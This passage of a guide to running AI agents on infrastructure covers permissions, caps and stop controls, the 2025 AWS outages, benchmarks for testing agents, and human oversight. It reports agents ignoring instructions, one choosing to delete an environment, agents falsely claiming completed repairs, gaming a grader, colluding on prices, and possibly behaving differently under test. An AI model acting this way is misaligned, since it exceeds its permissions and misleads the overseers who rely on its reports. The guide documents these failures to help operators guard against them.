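An operator can write "never restart more than five servers" in an agent's instructions, but a language model may misread or ignore the rule. In Shah's tests, Llama sometimes did this with an instruction to only report its findings. Limits in the surrounding software and equipment still apply when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

The simplest protection is to give the agent read-only credentials, which let it read data but not change it. The agent should have its own credentials, because one that borrows an engineer's can do everything the engineer can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. Where an agent does need to make changes, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for the particular job and checking permission again at every step. Otherwise, the agent could keep using a permission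 after the operator had withdrawn it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly argues that a consent screen at the start of a job doesn't help if nobody can stop the job halfway through.

A cap limits how many assets one action can affect, and a rate limit controls how often the agent can act. They work best together. Suppose an agent may restart up to five of a company's 500 servers at a time, and a mistaken diagnosis leads it to restart five every minute. If people take 30 minutes to notice, it will have restarted 150 servers. A rate limit of four actions an hour would reduce this to 20. But ten agents with separate limits could still restart 200 servers between them, so they need a shared limit.

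These limits can also block the right response. If malicious software is spreading through 200 servers, an agent that can isolate only 20 an hour will be too slow. The operator could set a higher limit for isolation than for restarts, or let a person raise the limit during an attack.

A safety interlock, such as one that stops a pump from running against a closed valve, should be independent of the agent. It needs its own sensor and controller, and the agent should not be able to change its settings. If the agent and the interlock rely on the same thermometer, a single fault can cause the agent to make a mistake and prevent the interlock from stopping it. Even an independent interlock protects only against the dangers its designers anticipated.

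Rollback means returning an asset to its earlier state. The software must save that state before the change, and engineers must test that they can restore it in time. Restoring an old state can be dangerous if other things have changed since, so the software should check the current state immediately before rolling back.

Finally, people need a way to stop the agent. A stop should prevent new actions, revoke the agent's credentials, and leave any half-finished action in a safe state. If the agent is switching chillers, for example, it might be safer to finish switching to the standby than to halt with both off. The stop also has to work when the network or login system has failed, and the only way to confirm that it does is to test it in an exercise.

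### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had a major outage in October 2025 in which ordinary automation made a change that it could not repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage at its data centres in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses.

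Two kinds of software keep those addresses up to date. A "Planner" monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly produces a new plan of which ones to use. Three "Enactors" in separate locations put the plans into effect. The outage began with an unlucky sequence of events:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
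3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its original check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor then deleted old plans as part of its normal clean-up, including the one that was now in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, this left DynamoDB's main address in the region with an empty DNS record and put the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. They also had to repair some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery.

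By the time DynamoDB came back, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers got the software working again by restricting incoming requests and restarting parts of it.

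Later that morning, automatic health checks made things worse. New virtual servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed some checks and passed others, and the software kept removing healthy machines and putting them back. This overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic failover, which ended the connection errors. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

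The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of two processes, and nothing in AWS's account involves AI. Human approval of each change would have been impractical because the system frequently updates hundreds of thousands of records. Better technical limits could have helped. The slow Enactor could have repeated its check just before each change, and the software could have refused to delete a plan that was in use or to publish an empty address list.

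AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the bug and add protections against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, which shares traffic between servers, can remove when health checks fail. The same kind of cap would stop an agent from restarting too many servers.

### The disputed outage of December 2025

An AI tool was involved in a smaller AWS incident two months later, but Amazon denies that AI was the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system customers use to analyse their AWS spending had been unavailable for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Amazon's coding assistant Kiro make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

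Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which is normally required. A senior employee described two such outages in recent months as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

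The two sides also disagree about the other outage. The employees said an earlier AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were caused by user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The accounts of the December incident are compatible, because Kiro could have chosen a destructive action and a mistake in its permissions could have let it carry that action out. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. A person could have made the same change, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to.

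In either case, the action should have needed approval. Deleting an environment is hard to reverse, even if the plan is to recreate it, and a fault in a cost-analysis tool is rarely too urgent to ask a colleague first. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Such a rule is most reliable when it applies to the action itself, so that an agent can't bypass it by using an engineer's unusually broad permissions.

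### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to handle incidents before any person sees them. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies limit their alarms mainly because waking an engineer is expensive. If an agent investigates first, a company can run thousands of checks instead of fifty and notice small problems early. In his scheme, the agent closes false alarms, makes some fixes automatically, and proposes others as code changes for an engineer to accept or reject. When it meets something new, it calls a person, with the evidence already prepared. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company around it.

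Tane suggests starting with one noisy alarm and giving an agent read-only access to the monitoring data. For two weeks, the agent posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often people reached a conclusion the agent had missed. This is a sensible way to test the agent's diagnoses, but it doesn't test whether its repairs would be safe.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many problems, but worries about the unusual incident in which an agent fails to recognise its limits, attempts a repair and makes matters worse. The people who then step in have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself, which may still be trying to fix things. He expects this to get harder as models improve, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more like that of a human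 colleague. He cites a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected.

Hochstein predicts such incidents but doesn't estimate how often they will happen. The October outage shows that the same pattern can occur with much simpler automation, since the health checks removed working machines until engineers turned off the automatic response. Tane's argument depends on agents knowing when to call for help, but he gives no measurements of how reliably they do.

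Anthropic's practice falls between the two positions. In *Claude on call*, an engineer describes an agent that responds first when the company's software-testing system fails, and posts its initial analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, a colleague reported that about 44 tests were not running. The agent traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off, and advised that it was safe to switch back. A person switched it back, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal. When the agent proposes a code change, an engineer reviews it before it is applied.

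The same engineer has a separate agent that can turn feature flags up or down on its own during software releases. Flags are suited to this because changes to them are easy to reverse and can start with a small share of traffic. However, the agent works with the engineer's own permissions, similar to what the employees described at Amazon, so its safety may depend on limits elsewhere.

One way to reduce the danger Hochstein describes is to limit the number of repairs an agent may attempt. Suppose 90% of incidents are routine, and that a repair works 95% of the time on routine incidents but only 10% of the time on unusual ones. The first repair then works in about 87% of incidents. If it fails, the chance that the incident is unusual rises from 10% to 67%, and a second attempt has only a 38% chance of working. After two failures, the chance of success falls to 12%. (This assumes that the results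 of repeated attempts are independent within each type of incident.)

These figures support calling a person after the first failure and returning the agent to read-only access. The agent should give engineers a list of every change it made, with the time and the previous state, so they can separate its effects from the original fault. Other agents also need to stop making repairs, or one of them may undo the engineers' work. The limit won't help if the first repair causes the damage, so even the first repair needs to be small and reversible.

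## Testing an agent before and after it goes into service

How much authority an operator gives an agent depends on how often the agent is right, which the operator can learn only by testing. A sensible sequence starts with tests that can't damage anything. The agent first works through records of past incidents, then repairs faults that engineers have deliberately caused in a copy of the system. Next it runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data but the software records its decisions instead of carrying them out. If it does well, the operator lets it take a few kinds of action on a few assets. Testing continues after that, because the equipment, the data and the agent's underlying model all change.

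### Replaying past incidents

A replay gives the agent the telemetry, logs and work orders that existed when a past alarm went off, then compares its diagnosis with the cause that engineers eventually found. The records must not include anything recorded after the alarm. If they contain the next day's work order for replacing a clogged strainer, the agent can copy the answer. The test also needs some false alarms, because otherwise it won't penalize an agent that treats every alarm as real.

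AssetOpsBench tests agents on historical records in a similar way. Patel and colleagues spent 18 months working with reliability engineers on its 141 scenarios about chillers and air handling units. Of these, 99 need one specialised agent and 42 need several. Each scenario has a description of a correct response. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compares the agent's work with this description and scores whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified the result.

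The researchers also tested the grader on 40 tasks that four experts had graded. GPT-4.1's grades matched the experts' only 69% of the time, so the researchers chose Llama 4 Maverick, whose grades matched more closely. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for task completion and 0.79 for data retrieval, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the models being tested, so it graded its own work, which makes small differences between its results and the other models' hard to trust.

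GPT-4.1's 65% with a step-by-step supervisor was the best result of the seven models tested. With a fixed plan, GPT-4.1 fell to 38% and no model exceeded 46%. Agents failed to ask for clarification when they needed it about 10% of the time, so the researchers let the specialised agents ask the supervisor questions. This raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

The agents also often claimed to have completed more than they had. The researchers used software to search 881 records of agents' work for new kinds of failure, and it found 122 such cases. In a maintenance department, a false claim like this could close the work order on a machine that nobody has repaired. A test should therefore check the state of the asset as well as the agent's account of it.

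In Scenario 507, the earlier question about Chiller 9's energy consumption, the right answer is that the data can't support a forecast. A grader that checked only for a number would mark a wrong answer correct. A test needs to mix such questions with answerable ones, because otherwise an agent could pass by always reporting insufficient data.

These scores come from models much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and its 65% was still the highest published score in May 2026, according to Mandarapu and Kunkunuru. AssetOpsBench also tests agents only on analysing records and recommending work. They never operate a chiller, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that their actions were safe.

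### Why test cases resemble each other more than real incidents do

Test writers usually draw on the same few machines and the same list of known faults. They also need answers they can verify, so they leave out incidents that nobody could explain. Real incidents can involve new equipment, several faults at once, or failures that nobody thought to list.

Agents that do well on one kind of asset may do poorly on another. Patel and colleagues' agents had nearly perfect results on 42 scenarios from a system already used to assess asset health, but they completed only 4 of 15 scenarios (26.7%) about compressor faults on a metro train. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, but even the top of that range is below GPT-4.1's score on the original test.

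In a competition based on AssetOpsBench, public scores were weak evidence of how well agents would handle unfamiliar kinds of asset. Teams improved their agents on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 11 hidden ones involving such assets. Planning scores fell by an average of 11 points on the hidden scenarios. In the execution part, where agents carried out plans, the public leader fell from 8 correct answers to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* concludes that public execution scores don't predict hidden ones, because the correlation between them was −0.13 across 13 teams.

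However, luck could explain much of this. The score of an agent with a true success rate of 60% would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on 11 scenarios. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation, which is too wide to rule out a moderate positive relationship.

Even a change of wording can lower a model's test score. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents 8,296 multiple-choice questions about which sensors can reveal which failures in ten kinds of industrial asset. OpenAI's o1 model answered 60.4% of the single-answer questions correctly, about the same as the 60.2% average of three human experts on a smaller selection. When the researchers reworded the questions and relabelled the options, o1's score fell to 44.2%. o1 is an older model,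 and the questions test knowledge rather than the ability to investigate a machine, but an operator could test a current agent by altering questions in the same way and comparing its scores.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three ways to check whether a ranking of agents will hold up. The least demanding is to hold back some randomly chosen cases for testing. A harder test is to hold back a whole type of asset, for example by choosing the best agent on chillers and then testing it on hydraulic pumps. The third is to change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming Chiller 6 or adding irrelevant information. The paper's scoring formula still needs testing, but the checks require few resources.

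Another approach is to generate more cases automatically. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends AssetOpsBench to power transformers. Its software searches the research literature for likely faults, writes scenarios, and rejects those that are duplicates or need data the agent can't get. It can also write questions the agent should decline to answer because data is missing or a machine name is invalid. But a single language model writes all the scenarios, so they may still resemble each other in ways that a check for duplicates won't catch.

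Incidents unlike the test cases can cause a large share of an agent's failures even if they are rare. Suppose 95% of real incidents resemble the test cases and the agent handles 95% of these correctly, but it handles only 30% of the rest correctly. Its overall failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 8%, rather than the 5% found in testing. The unfamiliar 5% of incidents cause about 42% of the failures.

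### Injecting faults into a copy of the system

A replay can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. To find out, engineers build a working copy of the system, break it in a known way, and let the agent try to repair it. AIOpsLab and ITBench are two well-known tests that do this for online services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises both for mostly injecting one fault into an otherwise quiet system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. An alert can also clear for reasons other than a repair, such as a drop in traffic.

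The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of ITBench that tests only diagnosis, using recorded data from 59 incidents. An agent scores zero unless it names every component that caused the failure. Naming extra components lowers its score, so if a failure has two causes, an agent that names both and one unrelated component gets 67%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the test launched in May, according to *ITBench-AA* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol leads the more recent leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

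Longer investigations weren't more accurate. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 and scored 30%. Models that investigated for too long tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct repair. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. SREGym therefore tests diagnosis and repair, on 90 problems that include failing disks, overlapping faults and harmless background disturbances. Depending on the model and software, agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems and repaired 40% to 79%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so these results are somewhat out of date too.

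Incident-Arena, from October 2026, tests newer models and defines success more strictly. The service must stay healthy under continued traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent also must not damage data or change anything outside its permitted scope. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding about 64% of the time at its best setting and 59% on average. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%.

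The agents often failed even when they made the right repair. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of these passed. In about half of the failed trials, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. Most of the rest failed a safety check, and some agents undid their own repair by making further changes. On tasks with several faults, the agent made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials, and declared the work complete in 549 of them.

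Fu and colleagues checked the tests themselves, confirming that a known correct repair passed each one and that doing nothing failed. This is a useful check for any operator who writes such tests. They also had agents look for ways to cheat. In an earlier version, one agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own code on the grading machine.

Most of these tests give the agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 and earned most of its points for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second. Some agents made things worse, and one caused 50% more disruption to users than there was with no agent.

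The low repair rate partly reflects the design of the test. Each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes, and even the fastest method took a median of nearly seven minutes for its few successful repairs. Tian and colleagues also made the workload harsher than a normal hour and used mid-priced models, so stronger models might do better. Comparing results with and without the agent is still a good idea for any operator, because an agent can repair some faults and do more harm than good overall.

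All these tests use software, which engineers can rebuild after every trial. For physical equipment, they can use a simulator or add an error to the agent's copy of a sensor's readings.

### Keeping stock for a simulated year

Stock-keeping tests need to run longer, because a wrong order may not cause a problem for weeks. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It manages stock, orders and prices while dealing with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is an average over five runs.

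In a competitive version of a vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also began coordinating their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. A final balance doesn't show this behaviour, so a company that tested an agent only on profit could deploy one that fixes prices.

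In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real goods and customers. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, including maintaining its stock. The agent lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. A second phase with newer models and better tools made a profit, but people could still manipulate the agent. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. The company changed the models, tools and number of machines during the project, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

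Both tests leave out much of what a warehouse would need to check. Profit doesn't show how often the stock record matches what is on the shelf, because a small shop can make money even if its record is wrong. A warehouse with thousands of products would need to count the stock of a sample of them during the trial and compare the counts with the agent's records.

### What a success rate does and doesn't prove

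An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), if the trials are independent. This matters for an agent that does the same job every day. A test that allows several attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with a 65% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 27% chance of succeeding in all three. Patel and colleagues prefer to measure success in every attempt for industrial work, where there may be no chance to try again, although their main results are for single attempts.

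An agent's failures are often concentrated in certain kinds of task. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of failing on any task, while another always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth. Both score 90%, but running each task several times will tell them apart. The operator can then keep the second agent away from the tasks it can't do, but has to check everything the first one does.

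A test with no failures can also be misleading. If an agent has a failure rate of 1%, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of that length with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, and a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong actions in 10,000. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

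Repeating an incident provides less evidence than testing a different one. If the 300 trials are 30 incidents repeated ten times each, and the agent gives the same answer whenever an incident is repeated, the upper limit is nearer 10% than 1%. If the trials are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of action, the upper limit for each kind is also nearer 10%, because there are only 30 trials of each.

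### Shadow mode and the first live actions

Shadow mode tests the agent on whatever happens to the real equipment, including incidents that nobody would have written into a test. The software records the time, the data the agent used, its diagnosis and the action it would have taken. Engineers should reach their own conclusions before they see the agent's, because otherwise they may adopt the agent's conclusions as their own.

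The trial should last for a set number of decisions rather than a set number of weeks. If an agent would start standby chillers about 20 times a week across a company's many data centres, collecting 300 decisions would take 15 weeks.

The engineers' decisions aren't always right either. Suppose they agree with the agent in 270 of the 300 cases, and investigators later find that the agent was wrong in 20 of the other 30. Its error rate is then at least 20 ÷ 300, or 6.7%. If the company also checks a sample of the agreed decisions and 2% were wrong, the estimate rises to about 8.5%.

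Shadow mode can't show whether the agent's repairs would have worked, because engineers repair the fault themselves and later data reflect their repair. To learn more, the operator has to let the agent act, starting with one type of reversible action on a few assets when an engineer is available.

Assigning alarms at random to the agent or an engineer helps, because otherwise the agent may get the easier ones and its results will look better than they should. After each action, someone should check that the fault stays fixed under normal load and after a restart, and that nothing else has changed. This catches the premature claims of success and short-lived repairs that were common in Incident-Arena.

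### Testing an agent in service

An agent that is working well may go months without encountering a serious fault, so engineers can plant faults to check sooner whether it still works. For example, they might add two degrees to a thermometer reading and time how long the agent takes to notice. They should alter only the copy of the data that the agent reads, so that safety interlocks and the control room still get the true values. They also need to intercept any action by the agent that would be harmful when there is no real fault.

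Planting faults also lets testers measure the detection rate, which they can't get from alarm records alone. If an agent detects 57 of 60 planted faults, its detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%. The faults should vary and look realistic, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and phrases from their instructions that might have revealed the test.

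The operator uses drift checks to look for changes that could make earlier test results out of date. The operator can compare current sensor readings with those from the trial, and track how often the agent proposes each action and how often engineers reject it. A sudden fall in proposals could mean the equipment is healthier or a data feed has stopped. If the supplier updates the agent's language model, the operator should repeat the replay and fault-injection tests before using the new version, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement.

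The operator also needs a rule for deciding when errors have become too common. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions a week and normally gets 5% of them wrong, an average of one a week. A rule that triggers at four or more errors in a week would give a false warning about once every 63 weeks. If the error rate rose to 20%, the rule would trigger in 59% of weeks, so the operator would probably notice the change within two weeks.

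Staff need to practise running the system with the agent turned off. The exercise should measure how long they take to notice a fault, diagnose it and restore service. If a server hall overheats 20 minutes after its cooling fails and staff need 30 minutes to restore it, the company can't safely turn off the agent, even if it is performing badly.

### When to widen or withdraw authority

It is best to set the criteria before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For the agent that starts standby chillers, they might look like this (the figures are only examples):

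| Evidence | Before widening authority | Return to approval before action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | None in the last 300 | Four or more in a week of 20 |
| Planted faults detected | At least 54 of 60 | Fewer than 48 of 60 |
| Recovery times | No worse than when engineers act | Clearly worse over a month |
| Claims of completed work | All correct in a sample of 100 | Any false claim that left equipment at risk |
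| Actions outside the permitted list | None | Any |
| Practice without the agent | Staff restore cooling in time | Not applicable |

A single action outside the permitted list is enough reason to withdraw the agent's authority, because it means the agent attempted something it shouldn't have and the technical limits failed to stop it. The operator should also suspend authority after a change of model or major equipment until the agent passes the earlier tests again.

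An agent's authority should expand one step at a time, to either a new action or more assets. If the agent gets both at once and errors increase, the cause will be harder to find. Evidence for one action also doesn't carry over to another. Three hundred successful starts of a standby chiller are weak evidence that the agent can safely stop a faulty one, so the count of successful stops should start at zero.

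## Keeping human supervisors able to intervene

The earlier example of when an agent should ask for approval assumed that reviewers catch 70% of its wrong actions. Real reviewers may do much worse. Some notice the problem too late, and others can check the agent's conclusion only against the agent's own evidence. Approval and vetoes therefore protect an asset only if supervisors' working conditions let them properly check the agent's decisions.

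### What a supervisor needs

To change an outcome, a supervisor needs:

- notice that there is a decision to make
- time to respond before the harm happens
- information that doesn't come only from the agent
- the skill to interpret that information
- the authority to stop or change the action

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, compile a similar list from law, psychology and philosophy. They add that supervisors must want to reduce the risk and be able to control their own attention, which is hard for anyone if the job is very dull. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also includes coordination, since supervisors who share the work need to know which of them should respond.

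A weakness in any of these conditions limits how many wrong actions a supervisor can stop. Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of wrong actions, has enough time to respond to 80% of those, finds independent evidence for 70% of the remainder, and interprets it correctly 90% of the time. Even with full authority, the supervisor stops only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 45%, of the wrong actions. Noticing every wrong action would raise this to 50%, while finding independent evidence 95% of the time would raise it to 62%. It therefore helps to identify the weakest condition before spending money on more noticeable alarms.

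A supervisor can have formal authority that has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), supervisors without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those with one.

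Approval before action and supervision with a veto have different weak points:

| Need | Approval before action | Supervision with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The request alerts the supervisor | The supervisor may have to spot the action unprompted |
| Time | The agent waits, but the fault may get worse | The supervisor must respond before the action takes effect |
| Independent information | Missing if the request contains only the agent's evidence | Missing for the same reason, with less time to look for it |
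| Skill | Enough to judge a proposal | Enough to judge it quickly, or to undo it afterwards |
| Authority | The supervisor can refuse without being penalised | The stop control works immediately |

Supervisors can veto an agent's action only if they have enough time to notice the warning and check it. Suppose an agent announces each action ten minutes in advance. The engineer on duty takes ten minutes on average to see a message and five more to check it, so a veto is possible only if the engineer sees the message in the first five minutes. If the time taken to see a message follows an exponential distribution, the engineer can veto in time for about 39% of actions. With 30 minutes' warning, this rises to about 92%.

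Requiring approval gives the supervisor more time, but the supervisor may still lack the right information. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that AI that ranks and filters options narrows a commander's judgement before the commander starts to think. The same could happen in a plant if an agent offered an engineer three ways to deal with a clogged strainer, all based on a flow reading from a broken meter. The engineer might choose freely among them and have no reason to suspect the meter. Annett and Giordano want supervisors to be able to understand, challenge and override the system's output, and they consider passive monitoring insufficient. Their essay is an argument about military command and doesn't test these measures.

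### How many people it takes

The fleet of 10,000 machines in the earlier example produces about 209 alarms a day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the work takes:

- 209 × 15 ÷ 60 = about 52 staff hours

With six productive hours in a shift, one person can check 24 alarms, so the company needs nine people a day. If it has only two, they have less than four minutes per alarm.

If the two people spend a full 15 minutes on each alarm, they check 48 a day and leave about 161 unchecked. Under approval before action, the queue grows by about 161 proposals a day, while under supervision with a veto, the agent carries out about 161 unchecked actions a day. In both cases, the unchecked alarms include about seven of the nine or ten real faults, unless the staff can tell which alarms to check first.

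Nine people would also have little spare capacity, because they can check at most 216 alarms a day. If the alarms are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 14, so it will exceed 216 on roughly three days in ten. Hot weather that triggers many alarms at once would make the peaks much higher. Raising the alarm limit, as in the earlier calculation that cut the total to 71, would reduce the work to about 18 hours, or three people. A company that can't afford nine reviewers should raise the limit openly rather than let its staff do so informally by skimming.

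### How attention fades

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes how this decline led the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study it in a laboratory.

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second. They had to report when it moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that performance fell sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of a session of up to two hours. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

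Accounts differ on the size of the decline. The National Academies chapter puts it at about 10% after half an hour, and slower after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, presents results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75% of signals, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%.

Researchers also disagree about why people detect fewer signals. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when unsure, or stop looking. False reports often fall along with detections, which fits the last two explanations better than the first. The remedy depends on the cause, because supervisors who have stopped looking need a break, while those who are reluctant to report need an easy way to raise a doubt.

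These results apply most directly to someone who watches a screen in case an agent makes a mistake. An agent's mistakes can be far rarer than Mackworth's signals, which came every 100 seconds on average. The agent in the earlier testing example normally made one mistake a week. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, so vigilance could be worse in a control room than in the laboratory. An engineer who approves individual requests doesn't have to watch continuously, which is one advantage of approval over a veto.

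### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

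Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it detected about 81% of events when it detected 94%.

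Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good overall. In a plant, the events an agent mishandles may well be the unusual and expensive ones.

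Students working for course credit have less reason to check an automated system's output than engineers responsible for real equipment do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers judging matters they had no stake in.

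Experts can also be misled by an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 cases but replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The rate of these harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

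The largest of these experiments, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most of their ten rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, which was wrong about half the time. They changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures measure willingness to defer rather than error. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could make supervisors more trusting without making them better at checking.

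In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background, they estimated that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't show this because the cadets were volunteers at one academy and took the survey three years after the public did.

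The AI in these military experiments offered only a short identification, whereas an agent built on a language model may present its mistake in a fluent written diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task, interface and accountability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research in which people who received fluent help from language models felt they understood the material well but learned the least. These findings give reason to expect similar errors when engineers review an agent's diagnosis, but they don't establish the error rate, which an operator can measure by planting errors.

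### Losing the skill to take over

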